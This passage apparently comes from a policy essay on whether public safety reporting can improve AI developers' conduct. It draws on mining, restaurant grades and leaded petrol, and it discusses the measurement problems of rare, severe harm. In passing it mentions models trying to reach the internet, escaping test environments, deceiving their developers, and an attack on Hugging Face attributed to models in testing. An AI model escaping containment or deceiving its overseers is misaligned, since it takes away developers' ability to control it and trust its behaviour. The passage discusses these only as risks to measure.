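Reports can show improvement only if people agree on how to measure it. They agree fairly well on what counts as a mining injury or an hourly wage, but not on what counts as losing control of a model. One developer might count every attempt by a model to reach the internet, while another counts only the attempts that succeed. Even openness has no settled measure, as the rewritten Foundation Model Transparency Index showed.

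AI products also change too quickly for many measures to last. King and Lenox could follow the same plants for ten years, but an AI developer may replace its main model several times between two yearly reports. If the new model fails fewer tests, it might be safer, or the tests might have become too easy for it. Measures of the company last longer, such as how many days it takes to publish a safety report after a release.

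#### Readers who can understand and act

The information also has to be simple enough to communicate. A restaurant grade is a single letter, while few users will read one of Anthropic's risk reports to the end. The Future of Life Institute gives AI companies letter grades, but its reviewers can't inspect the companies' internal operations the way health inspectors can inspect a restaurant's kitchen.

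Readers must also be willing and able to use the information. A hospital buying an AI system can ask for test results and choose another supplier, but most people who use a chatbot at work can't choose which one their employer buys. Some of the people at risk aren't customers. Hugging Face couldn't have protected itself by reading OpenAI's system cards, because the attack came from models still in testing.

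Investors might be a better audience. The mining and carbon rules both worked by putting figures that were mostly public already into reports that shareholders read. Lawmakers could require listed AI developers to add a few safety figures to their shareholder reports, which would cost almost nothing. But shareholders care most about harm that the company will have to pay for, so this would do less to prevent harm to people who can't easily sue.

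#### Companies that know how to improve

Publishing a figure does little to change a company's conduct if the company can't improve the figure. A restaurant with a C for hygiene can clean its kitchen. AI developers can secure their test environments, staff their monitoring and spend longer on tests, so publishing figures on these could plausibly change what they do. But they don't yet know how to ensure that a very capable model never deceives them. A bad result on deception might still persuade a company to delay a release, though a delay is much more expensive than cleaning a kitchen.

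#### Rare and severe harm

The sixth condition is that it must be acceptable for some people to end up safer than others, because when companies only report a risk, some will reduce it and some won't. The book's example is leaded petrol, which Congress banned instead of requiring a label and letting drivers choose. Lead can cause serious brain damage in children, and lawmakers weren't willing to leave some communities more exposed than others. Similarly, a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would endanger people who had never used it, and other developers' caution wouldn't protect them.

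Yearly counts also do a poor job of distinguishing careful developers from careless ones when the harm is rare. Suppose a careful developer causes a severe incident once every ten years on average, and a careless one causes them twice as often. In a given year, the careful developer has a 90% chance of reporting none, and the careless one has an 82% chance. The careless developer has a better than one in three chance of reporting none over five years.

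Most mines never have a disaster, so inspectors count the violations that make one more likely. They cited the Upper Big Branch mine hundreds of times in the year before it exploded. The nearest equivalents in AI would be skipped tests, disabled monitoring, and models that escaped a test environment without hurting anyone. California's incident rules leave out most of these, and no inspector visits AI developers to count them.
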